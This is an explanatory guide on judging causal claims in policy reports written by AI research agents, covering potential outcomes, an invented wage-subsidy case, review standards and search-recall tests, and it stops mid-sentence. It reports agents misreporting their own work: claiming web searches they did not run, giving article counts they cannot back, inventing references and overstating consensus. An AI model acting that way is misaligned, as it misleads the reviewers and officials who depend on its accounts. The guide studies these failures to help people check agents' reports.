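# How to judge the causal conclusions language models draw from policy research

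## What a causal conclusion claims and how a language model comes to write one

A causal claim is a statement that changing one thing would change another, for example that paying employers part of a young worker's wage would get more young people into work. Researchers test such claims by evaluating single policies. Reviewers then use stated methods to combine the findings of many evaluations in a review called an evidence synthesis. Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a version of this work. A research agent is a language model that searches, opens documents and writes a cited report with little human help. Companies often sell such agents under the name "deep research".

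Readers of a language model's report have to decide whether to accept, correct or reject its causal conclusions, and the wording is a poor guide. The model might write "wage subsidies raise youth employment" because of randomised trials or a loose correlation, or without having opened any study.

### Association and effect

Two things are associated when they tend to occur together. For example, youth employment may be higher in regions that pay wage subsidies, which anyone with both sets of figures can check. An effect is harder to check because it involves something that did not happen. Statisticians commonly define effects in terms of potential outcomes, an idea that *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) traces to work on randomised experiments in the 1920s.

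The effect of the subsidy on a young jobseeker is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is her employment a year from now if the subsidy exists and Y(0) is her employment then if it does not. Only one of these outcomes will occur. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference: nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so nobody can observe the effect on that person. In Holland's example, a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, and nobody can observe the score the same child would have had after the standard programme. *Causal Inference* (2025) therefore treats the whole field as a missing-data problem.

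Holland also insisted that an effect is always relative to some alternative, a point easily overlooked in policy reports. A causal claim about a subsidy's effect compared with no help is different from one about its effect compared with job-search coaching, and the two effects may differ.

The usual way round the problem is to give up on the individual and estimate an average. Some people get the policy and supply the average of Y(1), while others go without and supply the average of Y(0). This works only if the two groups are comparable. Suppose that 60% of subsidised young people are in work a year later, against 50% of the rest, and that 58% of the subsidised group would have been in work anyway. Then:

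difference between the groups = effect on the subsidised group + difference there would have been anyway

10 percentage points = 2 + 8

Nobody observes the 58%, so researchers have to estimate it or make the last term disappear by assigning people to groups by lottery. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, in both measured and unmeasured characteristics. For this reason, the UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its central guidance on evaluation, treats the difference between randomised groups as the result of the policy alone. Without a lottery, researchers usually have to assume that they have measured and adjusted for every factor that could distort the comparison. *De-paradox Tree* (2026), which uses a job-training programme as its example, puts this assumption of "no unmeasured confounder" first among those that causal inference from observational data needs.

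The extra 8 points can arise in several ways. In confounding, a third factor drives both the policy and the outcome. Richer cities build more cycle lanes and richer people are healthier, so cities with cycle lanes have healthier residents even if the lanes do nothing. In reverse causation, the outcome drives the policy. Districts with more police officers can have more crime because governments send officers where crime is high. In selection, the people who join a programme already differ from those who don't. Volunteers for a training course may find jobs faster because they were keener to work in the first place. This could also be called confounding, with keenness as the third factor, but the separate name is a useful reminder to check how people entered the programme.

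### Six invented studies of a wage subsidy

The following example and its numbers are invented. A ministry asks a research agent whether wage subsidies raise youth employment. Six studies exist. Three are randomised trials, and the other three compare youth employment before and after the subsidy began, without a comparison group. The agent reports that "wage subsidies substantially raise youth employment".

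| Study | Estimated change (percentage points) | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | +1 | 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| Trial B | +3 | 2 | −0.9 to 6.9 |
| Trial C | +2 | 2 | −1.9 to 5.9 |
| Before-and-after D | +9 | 1 | 7.0 to 11.0 |
| Before-and-after E | +11 | 1 | 9.0 to 13.0 |
| Before-and-after F | +10 | 1 | 8.0 to 12.0 |

Each study used a sample of young people, and another sample of the same size would have produced a slightly different estimate. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which for Trial A is 1 ± 1.96 × 1. If researchers repeated an unbiased study many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true effect.

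All three trial intervals include zero, so no single trial rules out the possibility that the subsidy has no effect. This doesn't show that the subsidy has no effect, because Trial B is also compatible with a gain of nearly 7 points. Small studies often miss small effects, as the UK Government warns evaluators.

The before-and-after studies have narrow intervals far from zero, which makes them look stronger, but their standard errors account only for sampling error. A before-and-after study uses the old employment rate as a stand-in for Y(0). If a recovering economy would have added 8 points anyway, a subsidy worth 2 points would appear to add 10, and the standard error would still be 1. A larger sample would shrink the standard error but would not remove the 8-point error. The six estimates can't show whether this happened, and how to pool studies of such unequal quality is a separate problem.

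### Five conclusions that reports run together

The agent's sentence about wage subsidies contains no place, no date and no alternative to the subsidy. A reader could take it for any of these conclusions:

1. Wage subsidies and youth employment are associated. This needs only comparable measurements of both.
2. A wage subsidy had an effect in one study. This needs, in addition, a credible estimate of what would have happened without the subsidy. Trial A has one, from its control group, and its best estimate is a single percentage point.
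3. Wage subsidies have an effect on average across studies. Now the search matters, because a reviewer who missed the disappointing studies will get the average wrong. The studies also have to be about similar enough policies, alternatives and outcomes, and the reviewer needs a defensible way of weighing them.
4. A wage subsidy will have an effect here. This needs a reason to expect that whatever made the subsidy work elsewhere is also present in the new place.
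5. The ministry should adopt a wage subsidy. This needs costs, rival uses of the money, and a judgement about what matters.

Applying a finding to a new place can be riskier than it seems. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of findings from leading economics and finance journals, includes 415 pairs of findings in which two studies examined the same or a comparable policy and outcome in different settings. In 124 pairs (30%), the studies reported different kinds of result (a rise, a fall, no significant effect or a mixture), and in 50 of those, one study found a rise where the other found a fall. The pairs are not a random sample of policy research, so 30% should not be read as a general rate of disagreement, but it is still a lot for well-published studies. The UK Government points out that the strict control over delivery that makes a trial trustworthy can also make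 its result less applicable to ordinary conditions.

The last step is to judge whether the effect is worth the money. Suppose, again inventing the figure, that a subsidy costs £3,000 per young person, so a hundred subsidies cost £300,000. If the effect is 2 points, they add two jobs at £150,000 each; if it is 10 points, they add ten jobs at £30,000 each. A ministry could sensibly pay £30,000 per job and refuse to pay £150,000, but it can't tell from the word "substantially" which price it faces. Even with a perfect estimate, it would still have to decide how much an extra job for a young person is worth compared with, say, a shorter hospital queue.

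### How a research agent produces a report

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit among the commercial systems. It describes research agents in general as converging on one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, contrasts these agents with older retrieval systems, which follow a fixed routine to fetch passages and answer from them. An agent chooses each step based on what it has found so far.

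To check a report, it helps to split the model's work into six steps: plan, search, open, extract, draft and cite. The model's prior, which is what it would answer from its training alone before reading the supplied studies, can affect every step. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) separates actions that bring in outside evidence, such as searching and reading, from planning, analysis and synthesis, whose output the model produces itself. The prior can clearly affect that output. It can also affect which evidence comes in, because the model picks the search terms and decides which results to open.

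When it plans, the agent breaks the ministry's question into smaller ones. If its training leads it to expect subsidies to work, it may plan to look up successful programmes and never check whether subsidised workers displaced others. An agent that fixes all its sub-questions at the start cannot use early findings to correct them, according to the *Deep Research* survey, but planning step by step can carry an early error forward.

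The model turns its plan into search queries, and "benefits of wage subsidies for young people" will bring up different papers from "wage subsidy randomised trial". *Failing to Falsify* (2026) points out that most earlier work on confirmation bias in language models examined how a model judges arguments it is given, whereas a model that searches can also be biased in which evidence it looks for. Studies can also be missed for reasons unrelated to the model's prior, including paywalls, hidden filtering inside the search tool and limits on the length of a search, as the UK Government notes in its advice on using AI for evidence reviews.

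The agent then decides which documents to open, and it may open very few. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna with web search opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), while Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (about 2%). The agents had to rely on search results for the rest. Luna's search snippets had a median length of 585 characters. A snippet of that length may include "employment rose by 10 points" but omit that the study had no comparison group, leaving the model with only its prior expectations about what is missing.

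Extraction turns an opened document into notes. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a system in which several reader agents extract information, an aggregator condenses it into a short report on each task, and a writer composes the final text. A standard error that a reader agent leaves out is unlikely to reach the writer. The model's prior matters at this stage when a study contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments on such conflicts. Models kept to their memorised answer 47% of the time in one and followed the supplied text 96% of the time in the other. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the supplied text.

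When the agent drafts, it has to combine conflicting notes into one sentence. If the estimates from trials are near 2 points and those from before-and-after studies are near 10, the prior can influence which the agent favors. The agent can also state a conclusion drawn from many sources more strongly or more broadly than those sources support, which is called smoothing. Finally, the agent attaches citations. The multi-agent system above tags each piece of evidence with its source page, so a reader can trace a claim back to a document, but the tag doesn't show whether the document influenced the claim.

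*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) traces how a user's wrong suggestion affects these steps. The study asked agents questions with known answers, using small collections of fictional documents. In some runs, the user named a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The step at which this suggestion did harm varied by model. GPT-5.6 Luna's searches turned up evidence for the right answer 55.5 percentage points less often than without the suggestion, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Qwen3-Next found that evidence only 9.5 points less often but opened it 32.5 points less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 found and opened the evidence about as often as without the suggestion, but its accuracy still fell by 15.2 points. Three other Claude models, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, showed no detectable harm.

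This is good evidence that a starting belief can cause errors at more than one step. It is weaker evidence about the agents' own priors, because the wrong idea came from the user and deference could explain the result. When Xiao and Yu had the agents state their own first guess, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

### Grounded and prior-driven conclusions

A conclusion is grounded if the cited studies support it and it would have been different had they found something different. It is prior-driven if it would have been the same whatever the supplied studies had found. As with the jobseeker, there are two potential outcomes to compare, here the report the model wrote from the six studies and the report it would have written had those studies found nothing. Unlike the jobseeker's missing outcome, the second report can be obtained, because anyone can alter the studies and run the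 model again. Tests for the prior's influence work this way. One rerun is weak evidence, though, because a model can give different answers to identical prompts.

Some bad conclusions fit neither definition. An agent that wrote "substantially" because it took the before-and-after studies at face value was responding to the evidence, and would have written something else if those studies had found no effect. Its mistake was giving them too much weight. An agent that wrote "substantially" because its training inclined it toward that answer made a different mistake, though its report could match the first word for word.

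A correct conclusion also doesn't prove that the model used the studies. Lee and colleagues gave models the setting, policy and outcome of published studies in the *EconCausal* collection, withheld the results, and asked for the direction of the effect. The best models were right about 84% of the time. A model that can predict results this well can write many correct reports without using its sources.

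The guesses also tend to favour the results that supporters of government intervention would expect. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on findings where supporters of intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. Seventeen were more accurate when the published result matched the pro-intervention expectation. Average accuracy across all 20 was 70.3% on those findings and 59.8% on findings that matched the free-market expectation. Matching the questions for difficulty narrowed the gap only from 10.5 points to 9.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 leaned slightly the other way. The gap was widest in healthcare, close to zero in trade and moderate in labour policy, which includes wage subsidies.

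Models are worst at guessing that a policy made no detectable difference. Across the *EconCausal* tasks, they correctly identified 78% of the increases that studies reported but only 19% of the non-significant effects. If all six wage-subsidy studies had found no detectable effect, a model writing from its prior expectations would probably still have reported one.

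## Choosing the standard the report must meet

Before opening the agent's report, a judge should write down the exact question and the standard an answer has to meet. Systematic reviewers, who do the strictest kind of evidence synthesis, set out their question and methods in a protocol before they start searching. The US National Academies recommended public protocols and prespecified methods in 2011, and *Assessing Quality, Transparency, and Reporting of Individual Studies* (Moher, 2026) gives the purpose as minimising author bias. A report's judge and its author can both bend the rules towards an answer they have already seen.

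### The question on one page

Reviewers usually break a question into population, intervention, comparison and outcome, or PICO for short. A policy question also needs a setting. For the wage subsidy, the ministry's page might look like this (the details are again invented):

| Element | What the ministry writes |
|---|---|
| Population | People aged 18 to 24 who have been out of work for at least three months |
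| Policy | Paying private employers half the wage for six months, at £3,000 per young person |
| Comparison | The help that jobseekers already get |
| Outcome | Share in paid work twelve months after the subsidy begins |
| Setting | This country, now. Studies from elsewhere count if there is a reason to expect a similar effect here |
| Studies that count | Those with a comparison group |
| Smallest effect worth paying for | 5 percentage points |

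The last row comes from the budget. If the ministry will pay at most £60,000 for each extra young person in work, a £3,000 subsidy has to add at least 3,000 ÷ 60,000 = 0.05 jobs, or five for every hundred subsidies. This gives the agent's word "substantially" a meaning that can be checked against studies.

Suppose instead that the judge reads "wage subsidies substantially raise youth employment" first and then decides how to check it. The three trials average 2 points and all six studies average 6 (a simple average is crude, but adequate here), so the subsidy reaches 5 points only if the judge counts every study. Both rules are defensible, since trials give a more credible comparison but discarding half the evidence looks wasteful. A judge who has just read a fluent, confident report, and whose minister likes the scheme, will probably find the argument for counting every study more persuasive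 than they would have before reading the report.

The judge can also choose the comparison (no help, or job-search coaching) and the outcome (any job, or only a job that lasts after the payments stop). Two defensible options for each of these three choices give eight versions of the question, and the report needs to answer only one correctly to look right.

The written standard can still change. If every trial turned out to have measured employment at six months, rejecting them all for lacking a twelve-month figure would be unreasonable. Moher's summary of the 2011 standards tells reviewers to document any change to a protocol. A judge can likewise note the date of the change, the reason for it and what the verdict would have been under the original rule.

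It is only fair to give the agent most of this page too, since a vague request invites a vague answer. It may be better to withhold the 5-point threshold. Xiao and Yu found that some agents search less well after a user has suggested an answer, and the agent could treat the threshold as a suggestion.

### What each human standard is for

Systematic reviews replaced documents much like an agent's report. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* explains that these were summaries in which a single author described the state of a field, and that strict standards govern how systematic reviewers work and what they report. Several standards now exist for different purposes.

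Authors register a protocol by depositing it in a public register before they start. Anyone can then compare what they planned with what they did. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether the authors never meant to look at long-term employment or dropped it because the results were disappointing.

Conduct standards cover how reviewers do the work. Cochrane, an international network that reviews health evidence, publishes the Methodological Expectations of Cochrane Intervention Reviews (MECIR). The Campbell Collaboration, which reviews social policy, has its own version, MECCIR, which is the natural choice for a wage subsidy. Both require two people to decide independently which studies qualify, so that one person's mistake doesn't exclude a study.

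PRISMA 2020 is a checklist of 27 items that authors should report, including their search strategy and any automation tools they used. It is a standard for reporting only, so authors can properly report a poor search, such as a brief search of a single database.

AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS are tools for appraising a finished review. AMSTAR 2 has 16 items on methods, seven of them critical, and a weakness on one critical item is enough to lower the overall rating to "low". The critical items include the protocol, the search, the reasons for excluding studies and the use of risk-of-bias judgements in the conclusions. ROBIS assesses bias in the review itself. It covers the eligibility rules, study selection, data collection and synthesis, and ends with a judgement on whether the conclusions follow from the evidence.

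One ROBIS question is whether the reviewers avoided emphasising results because they were statistically significant. It is especially relevant to the subsidy report because all three before-and-after studies found significant results and none of the three trials did. An agent that emphasised results for their significance would have relied on the weaker half of the evidence.

ROBIS also has an optional first step for checking whether a review's question matches the reader's, whereas AMSTAR 2 has no item on whether findings apply elsewhere. That makes ROBIS the better fit for someone who has to accept or reject a policy conclusion, though it takes longer to learn and use. When assessors tried both tools on 200 health reviews, their times levelled off after about five reviews with AMSTAR 2 and twelve with ROBIS. The median assessment took 51 minutes with AMSTAR 2 and 64 with ROBIS, excluding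 the time needed to read the review.

All these tools predate research agents. Jay, Morgan and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews* that PRISMA 2020, AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS do not capture which model and version reviewers used, what prompts they gave it, at which stages they used it, or how humans oversaw it. They propose a separate disclosure index for these details, and the last row of the following table covers them too.

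| What human reviewers should do | What it guards against | What to look for in a model's report |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the question and methods in a protocol | Choosing rules that suit the results | A plan saved before the first search, with later changes and the reasons for them |
| State which studies count | Letting in weak studies because they agree | A rule on designs, places and dates that explains why each subsidy study is in or out |
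| Search widely and report how | Missing disappointing studies | The sources searched, the exact queries and the dates |
| Have two people select studies and extract data | One person's slips | A second check by a person or a different model, with a record of disagreements |
| List excluded studies with reasons | Quietly dropping unwelcome results | The relevant-looking studies that the agent left out, and why |
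| Judge each study's risk of bias | Treating a weak design as a strong one | A separate judgement on each study, ideally with a recognised tool such as RoB 2 or ROBINS-I |
| Combine results by a suitable method | Averages that mix unlike studies | A stated method, with separate results for the trials and the before-and-after studies |
| Rate the certainty of the whole body of evidence | Overconfidence | A rating with reasons, for instance under the GRADE system |
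| Match the conclusion to the results | Spin | The size of the effect, its uncertainty, and wording that goes no further than either |
| Declare funding and interests | Hidden pressure on the findings | Who paid for the studies, and any stake the report's authors have in the AI tool |
| Disclose any use of AI | Errors that nobody can trace | The model, version, date, prompts, stages of use and human checks |

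The first row is the easiest to fake, even by accident. A model asked to describe its methods after the fact can write a plausible account that may read just like a protocol. The judge therefore needs the saved, timestamped plan or the log of the run. If neither exists, the correct entry is "no protocol", even if the methods paragraph looks tidy.

### The rules for reviewers who use AI

Most guidance on AI in evidence synthesis is now based on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis). According to Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, people from Cochrane, Campbell and an international group on review automation began the work, and more than 30 authors from other organisations joined them. The group posted a first version in September 2024 and expanded it to three papers in summer 2025. One paper contains recommendations for everyone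 involved, including reviewers, publishers and toolmakers. Another covers building and evaluating tools, and the third covers selecting and using them.

In November 2025, Cochrane, Campbell, JBI (an evidence organisation based at the University of Adelaide) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence based a shared position for their authors on RAISE. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) makes those authors accountable for the content, methods and findings of a review, including the decision to use AI and its effect on the result, so they cannot excuse an error by blaming the model. In the ministry, the official who signs the advice would reasonably bear the same responsibility.

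Before using an AI tool, authors must be able to show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They must also justify using it for their particular review, even if there is evidence that it works in general. A tool tested on drug trials in English might do badly on labour-market studies in Portuguese. Where the existing tests are a poor match, authors may have to pilot the tool on their own material. They should make and report these decisions in the protocol.

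Authors then have to disclose any AI that made or suggested a judgement. The statement lists decisions about which studies qualify, risk-of-bias assessments, data extraction, synthesis, certainty ratings, and text that summarises the strength of the evidence or its implications. Authors generally don't have to disclose help with spelling and grammar. For each use, they should report the tool, version and date, what they used it for and why that was justified, any interest they have in the tool, and its limitations and their likely impact. Where practical, they should also publish the prompts and outputs.

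A research agent does nearly everything on that list. For the subsidy report, an adequate disclosure would include the agent's name, the date of the run, the prompts, and a statement such as "an analyst checked all six estimates against the original papers but did not repeat the search". The judge could use that statement to decide what to check next, which a label reading "AI-assisted" wouldn't allow.

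Nine of the statement's 13 authors also wrote RAISE, so the statement is more a formal adoption of RAISE than an independent check on it. The guidance is also still changing. Cochrane's methods report of September 2026 records a fourth version of RAISE, released in March, and a new subheading for AI disclosure in all Cochrane reviews.

The March version grades uses of AI by task. In the excerpts that Cochrane published, the top grade covers outputs that reviewers may use directly. The grades below it cover outputs that a person must check, outputs that reviewers may use only after testing the tool within the review, outputs suitable only for exploring or supplementing, and outputs that nobody should rely on. Agents that develop and run their own searches, such as Elicit and Undermind, get the top grade for early exploration of the literature, but with a warning that they "should not be used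 as part of any formal evidence retrieval". One reason is that their results depend heavily on which sources they can access.

Thomas and Hair add that reviewers who use AI to screen studies, extract data or assess quality must validate that use within the review, and that a person must check any text the AI drafts. They also distinguish summarisation from synthesis in their slides.

Under these rules, an unchecked agent's report cannot count as a systematic review, even if its conclusion is right. The judge can either treat it as a lead to follow up or carry out the missing checks. The grades describe tools as of February 2026, and models have improved since. A better model would be more likely to pass a test within the review, but someone would still have to run the test.

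A judge should write down which version of a standard applies, because more revisions are coming. In a separate September 2026 update, Cochrane reported work on a partial revision of PRISMA 2020 to cover AI tools, and on updates to the Cochrane and Campbell conduct standards. The National Academies' *Finding What Works in Health Care* project is revising the 2011 standards.

### Which standard is fair

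Many human reviews would fail the same checks. In the comparison of AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS on 200 health reviews, assessors rated 81% at high risk of bias and 73% as low or critically low in quality. Fewer than half had a protocol written in advance. Of the 68 Cochrane reviews, 37 were at low risk of bias, compared with one of the other 132.

These figures need some care because most of the reviews (85%) came out before 2018, when AMSTAR 2 was new, and the sample was neither random nor about social policy. The tools are also strict, and a review at high risk of bias can still reach the right answer. But according to the comparison, similar studies had found even higher failure rates, so it would be hard to argue that ordinary practice comes close to the ideal.

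The main argument for judging models by ordinary human practice is that a stricter standard can leave the reader with something worse. The ministry probably couldn't have got a Cochrane-quality review of wage subsidies by the end of the month. The alternative to the agent's report was a memo from a busy analyst who had read four papers and was relying on memory for a fifth. If the report is better than that memo, rejecting it for lacking a registered protocol leaves the ministry worse off. RAISE itself gives performance comparable to humans' as an example of what reviewers might consider adequate.

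On the other hand, the demands are there to prevent mistakes that lead to wrong conclusions, and a missed study does the same damage whoever missed it. Human reviewers often skip steps because they are slow and expensive. An agent can easily save a plan, log every query and list every excluded study, so there is less reason to let it skip them. Models' mistakes may also be harder to average out. If ten ministries use the same agent, they may all make the same error, whereas their own analysts would make different ones. Most of the models that Lee and colleagues tested leaned the same way, which suggests that switching models wouldn't always help.

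There is still little direct evidence on how finished AI-assisted reviews compare with traditional ones. Jay and colleagues plan to match each AI-assisted health review with two traditional ones and score them all on AMSTAR 2, with results due in mid-2027. Their study will cover reviews by people who reported using AI, which are quite different from reports that an agent wrote alone.

The field also has no consensus on what counts as "good enough" for the tools, as Flemyng acknowledges in *Right tool, right job*, which advises reviewers to set their thresholds in advance. *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) reports a survey of 92 people. Respondents expected more accurate searching and screening from systematic reviews than from other kinds, and they supported the use of AI as long as no error affected a review's findings or conclusions. Some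 found the questions confusing, so the survey is a rough guide at best, but the respondents' condition for using AI is sensible.

Rapid reviews offer a workable middle standard. Affengruber, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid review methods series*, describe them as using modified systematic review methods to save time while remaining systematic, transparent and reproducible. Often a single person screens the abstracts, which carries an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, according to the joint statement. Rapid reviews disclose this shortcut, so readers can allow for the risk, which they can't do when an agent's report takes the same shortcut without saying so.

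The joint statement suggests using AI as a second screener for rapid reviews. This helps more if the two screeners make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 13% of relevant studies, and either can keep a study in. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 0.13 × 0.13, or about 1.7%, of relevant studies. If the second repeats the first one's mistakes, the figure stays at 13%. Running the same model twice is likely to be closer to the second case, so a person or a different model makes a better check. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, by Cochrane's rapid-review specialists, warns that pressure for speed makes AI both especially appealing and potentially risky.

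The fairest approach is to require full honesty of the report and let the amount of work vary with the decision. No deadline justifies hiding how the search was done, leaving out known studies without a reason, or writing "substantially" when the average effect in the trials is 2 points. How many databases to search and how much to check twice can depend on who will use the result and how much error they can tolerate, both of which the joint statement tells reviewers to consider.

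A rapid review that is open about its shortcuts is enough if the ministry only wants to know whether a small pilot is worth running. If the ministry plans to spend £60 million subsidising 20,000 young people, it should insist on a full search and independent checks, and pay for them. The chosen standard should be written down with the question, before the agent answers, because a judge who likes the answer will be tempted to decide afterwards that a rapid review was enough.

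## Checking what the search found and missed

After writing down the standard, the judge can check the agent's search. The usual measure is recall, the share of all relevant studies that the search found. An agent that found three of six relevant studies has a recall of 50%. Recall alone doesn't show whether the agent's conclusion is wrong, because that depends largely on which three studies it missed.

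### When a missing study changes the answer

For a simple average, the error caused by missing studies is:

average of found studies − average of all studies = share missing × (average of found − average of missing)

Suppose the agent found Trials B and C but missed Trial A, which a regional government had posted only on its own website. Trials B and C average 2.5 points and Trial A found 1 point, so the agent's average is too high by 1/3 × (2.5 − 1) = 0.5 points. If Trial A had also found 2.5 points, missing it would have made the average less certain without changing it. Missing before-and-after study D would not affect the average, because the ministry's page rules out studies without a comparison group.

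A search can miss many studies without biasing the answer if those studies resemble the ones it found, but often they don't. Striking results are published more often than disappointing ones (publication bias), so even a thorough search of journals makes policies look more effective than they are.

Small trials make this worse. Trials B and C each have a standard error of 2, so either would need an estimate of about 3.9 points to be statistically significant. If many trials of this size were run, the true effect was 2 points, and journals published only significant gains, about one trial in six would be published, and their estimates would average about 5 points. The subsidy would seem to meet the ministry's threshold even though every published trial was run honestly and well.

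*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares nudge trials published in academic journals with trials run by nudge units. Nudges are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reworded letter. DellaVigna and Linos collected 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States. The nudges in these trials raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. In their model, selective publication, made worse by small trials, accounts for about 70% of the difference, and differences between the nudges account for most of the rest. As far as they knew, only 16 of the 126 trials had become academic papers. An agent that found every journal article on nudges could therefore still have reported an effect about six times the size of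 the one these units achieved.

Publication bias varies by field. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014) followed 221 survey experiments and found that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. The evidence is more reassuring for programmes that help people into work. In *Active Labour Market Policy Evaluations*, Card, Kluve and Weber (2010) examined 199 estimates from 97 studies and found no relation between whether a study was published and the sign or significance of its result. But they could compare only the studies they had found, and an evaluation that nobody wrote up would be missing from both the published and unpublished groups. A later analysis of 57 studies, *The effectiveness of active labour market policies*, still corrected for publication bias.

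Paywalls, language and age can also bias an answer, but only if the missed studies have different results from the ones found. An agent that can't read subscription journals may rely on free reports from the agencies that run the programmes. One that searches only in English may miss evaluations from countries whose employers respond differently, and one that favours recent work may miss subsidies tried in an earlier recession. For each gap, the judge should ask whether the missing studies are likely to have found larger or smaller effects.

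Grey literature, meaning reports published outside journals, is a partial remedy for publication bias because a ministry may post an evaluation that no journal would publish. Searching it takes time, though, and can add few studies. *A test-and-learn program to advance information retrieval methods with Artificial Intelligence* (Featherstone, 2026) reports that staff at Canada's Drug Agency check as many as 79 websites by hand for one type of report, which takes about 12.5 hours. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, by Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, reviewed 222 studies, of which 14 came from a web search and from following citations after a search of four databases. Of the 222 studies, 137 covered AI for screening studies and 42 covered AI for finding them.

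### A test against 102 known articles

Measuring recall properly requires a topic for which someone has already compiled a full list of relevant papers. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. A published review had identified 102 articles containing that exact phrase, of which 18 discussed the plume in substance and 84 mentioned it in passing.

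In July and August 2026, the researchers gave five AI tools the same prompt, which named the databases that the human reviewers had used. They counted an article only if the tool named it. They then ran two of the tools, both coding agents that work through the user's own browser, with and without a university library login.

| Tool | Model | Found, of 102 | Found with university login |
|---|---|---|---|
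| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | Not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | Not tested |
| All five together | | 57 | |

Many of the 102 articles hardly matter to a review, but the tools also missed important ones. They found between 4 and 12 of the 18 substantial articles.

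Much of the shortfall came from limited access to articles. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests and not Codex's. One publisher offers older articles only as scanned images, so a search can't match phrases inside them. The login gave the agents access to subscriptions and also unblocked some sites, and the test can't separate the two effects. The tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Even with the login, Claude Code found only 39% of the articles published before 2000.

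The researchers then gave all 102 articles to three tools so that they didn't have to search for them. The tools were Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, which answers from documents that the user uploads. All three recognised the 18 substantial articles, but Claude Code also classified 40% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Codex 79%.

Finally, the three tools each wrote a synthesis of the articles, and two experts scored them without knowing which tool had written each one. Both experts rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight. All three tools overstated the agreement in the literature, and one claimed "absolute consensus" although the prompt had ruled out such claims without evidence. The scores are rough, because the experts gave the same mark only 24% of the time and ranked the tools differently, and one of them had led the original human review.

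The study covered meteorology and ran each tool once per task on an entry-level paid plan, and stronger models have come out since. But the access barriers should also apply to policy research, which relies on many of the same kinds of journals and databases, because even a better model can't read an article that a website blocks.

The policy task is harder in one respect, because every relevant weather article contained the same two words, while a wage subsidy may be called a "hiring credit" or an "employment incentive". More of the policy literature is also on government websites, which are usually free to read but poorly indexed. Passing mentions will probably cause confusion here too, and could do more harm. An agent might count a paper on apprenticeships as another study supporting wage subsidies just because its introduction mentions them.

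Other tests have produced very different recall figures. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, asked seven agents to find the 19 papers behind a table in a review of heart-muscle research. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, found 54% of them on average over five runs, but its results ranged from 37% to 74%, so a single run is a poor measure of an agent's recall. Two of the other agents also invented references. In *TaxoBench* (2026), no agent found more than about 25% of the papers that experts had cited. This test may be too harsh, because *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) points out that human reference lists are incomplete and include papers cited for reasons unrelated to the topic, such as crediting software.

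Specialised tools may do better. Elicit reports that a single search retrieved 95% of the studies included in 888 Cochrane reviews. This is the company's own figure and comes from health research. The final report also may not use a study that the search retrieved among many others. Featherstone reports that Microsoft Copilot, then built on GPT-4, found 24% of the wanted studies across six Canadian projects, while the staff's usual methods found 99%. Because these results vary so much, the ministry needs to test the agent on its own question.

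### Four checks on the agent's search

The judge should first ask for every record the agent found, including those it rejected. Each entry should give the title, a link or identifier, the query that returned it, whether the agent opened it, and why the agent kept or dropped it. As with the protocol, the list should come from the software's log where possible, not from the agent's account. Romanov and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently failed to run web searches they had requested, and typically claimed to have run them.

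Readers need the list of articles a model found, because they can't check a total without it. In the test on weather articles, Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19. *PARIS* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for writing reviews, calls the numbers that agents write the least reliable output of a run. In one case, its agents gave both 13 and 19 for the same quantity because they had defined it differently.

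The second check is to see whether the agent found studies that the judge already knows about. Lagisz, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings*, set out the method for database searches, and it adapts easily to agents:

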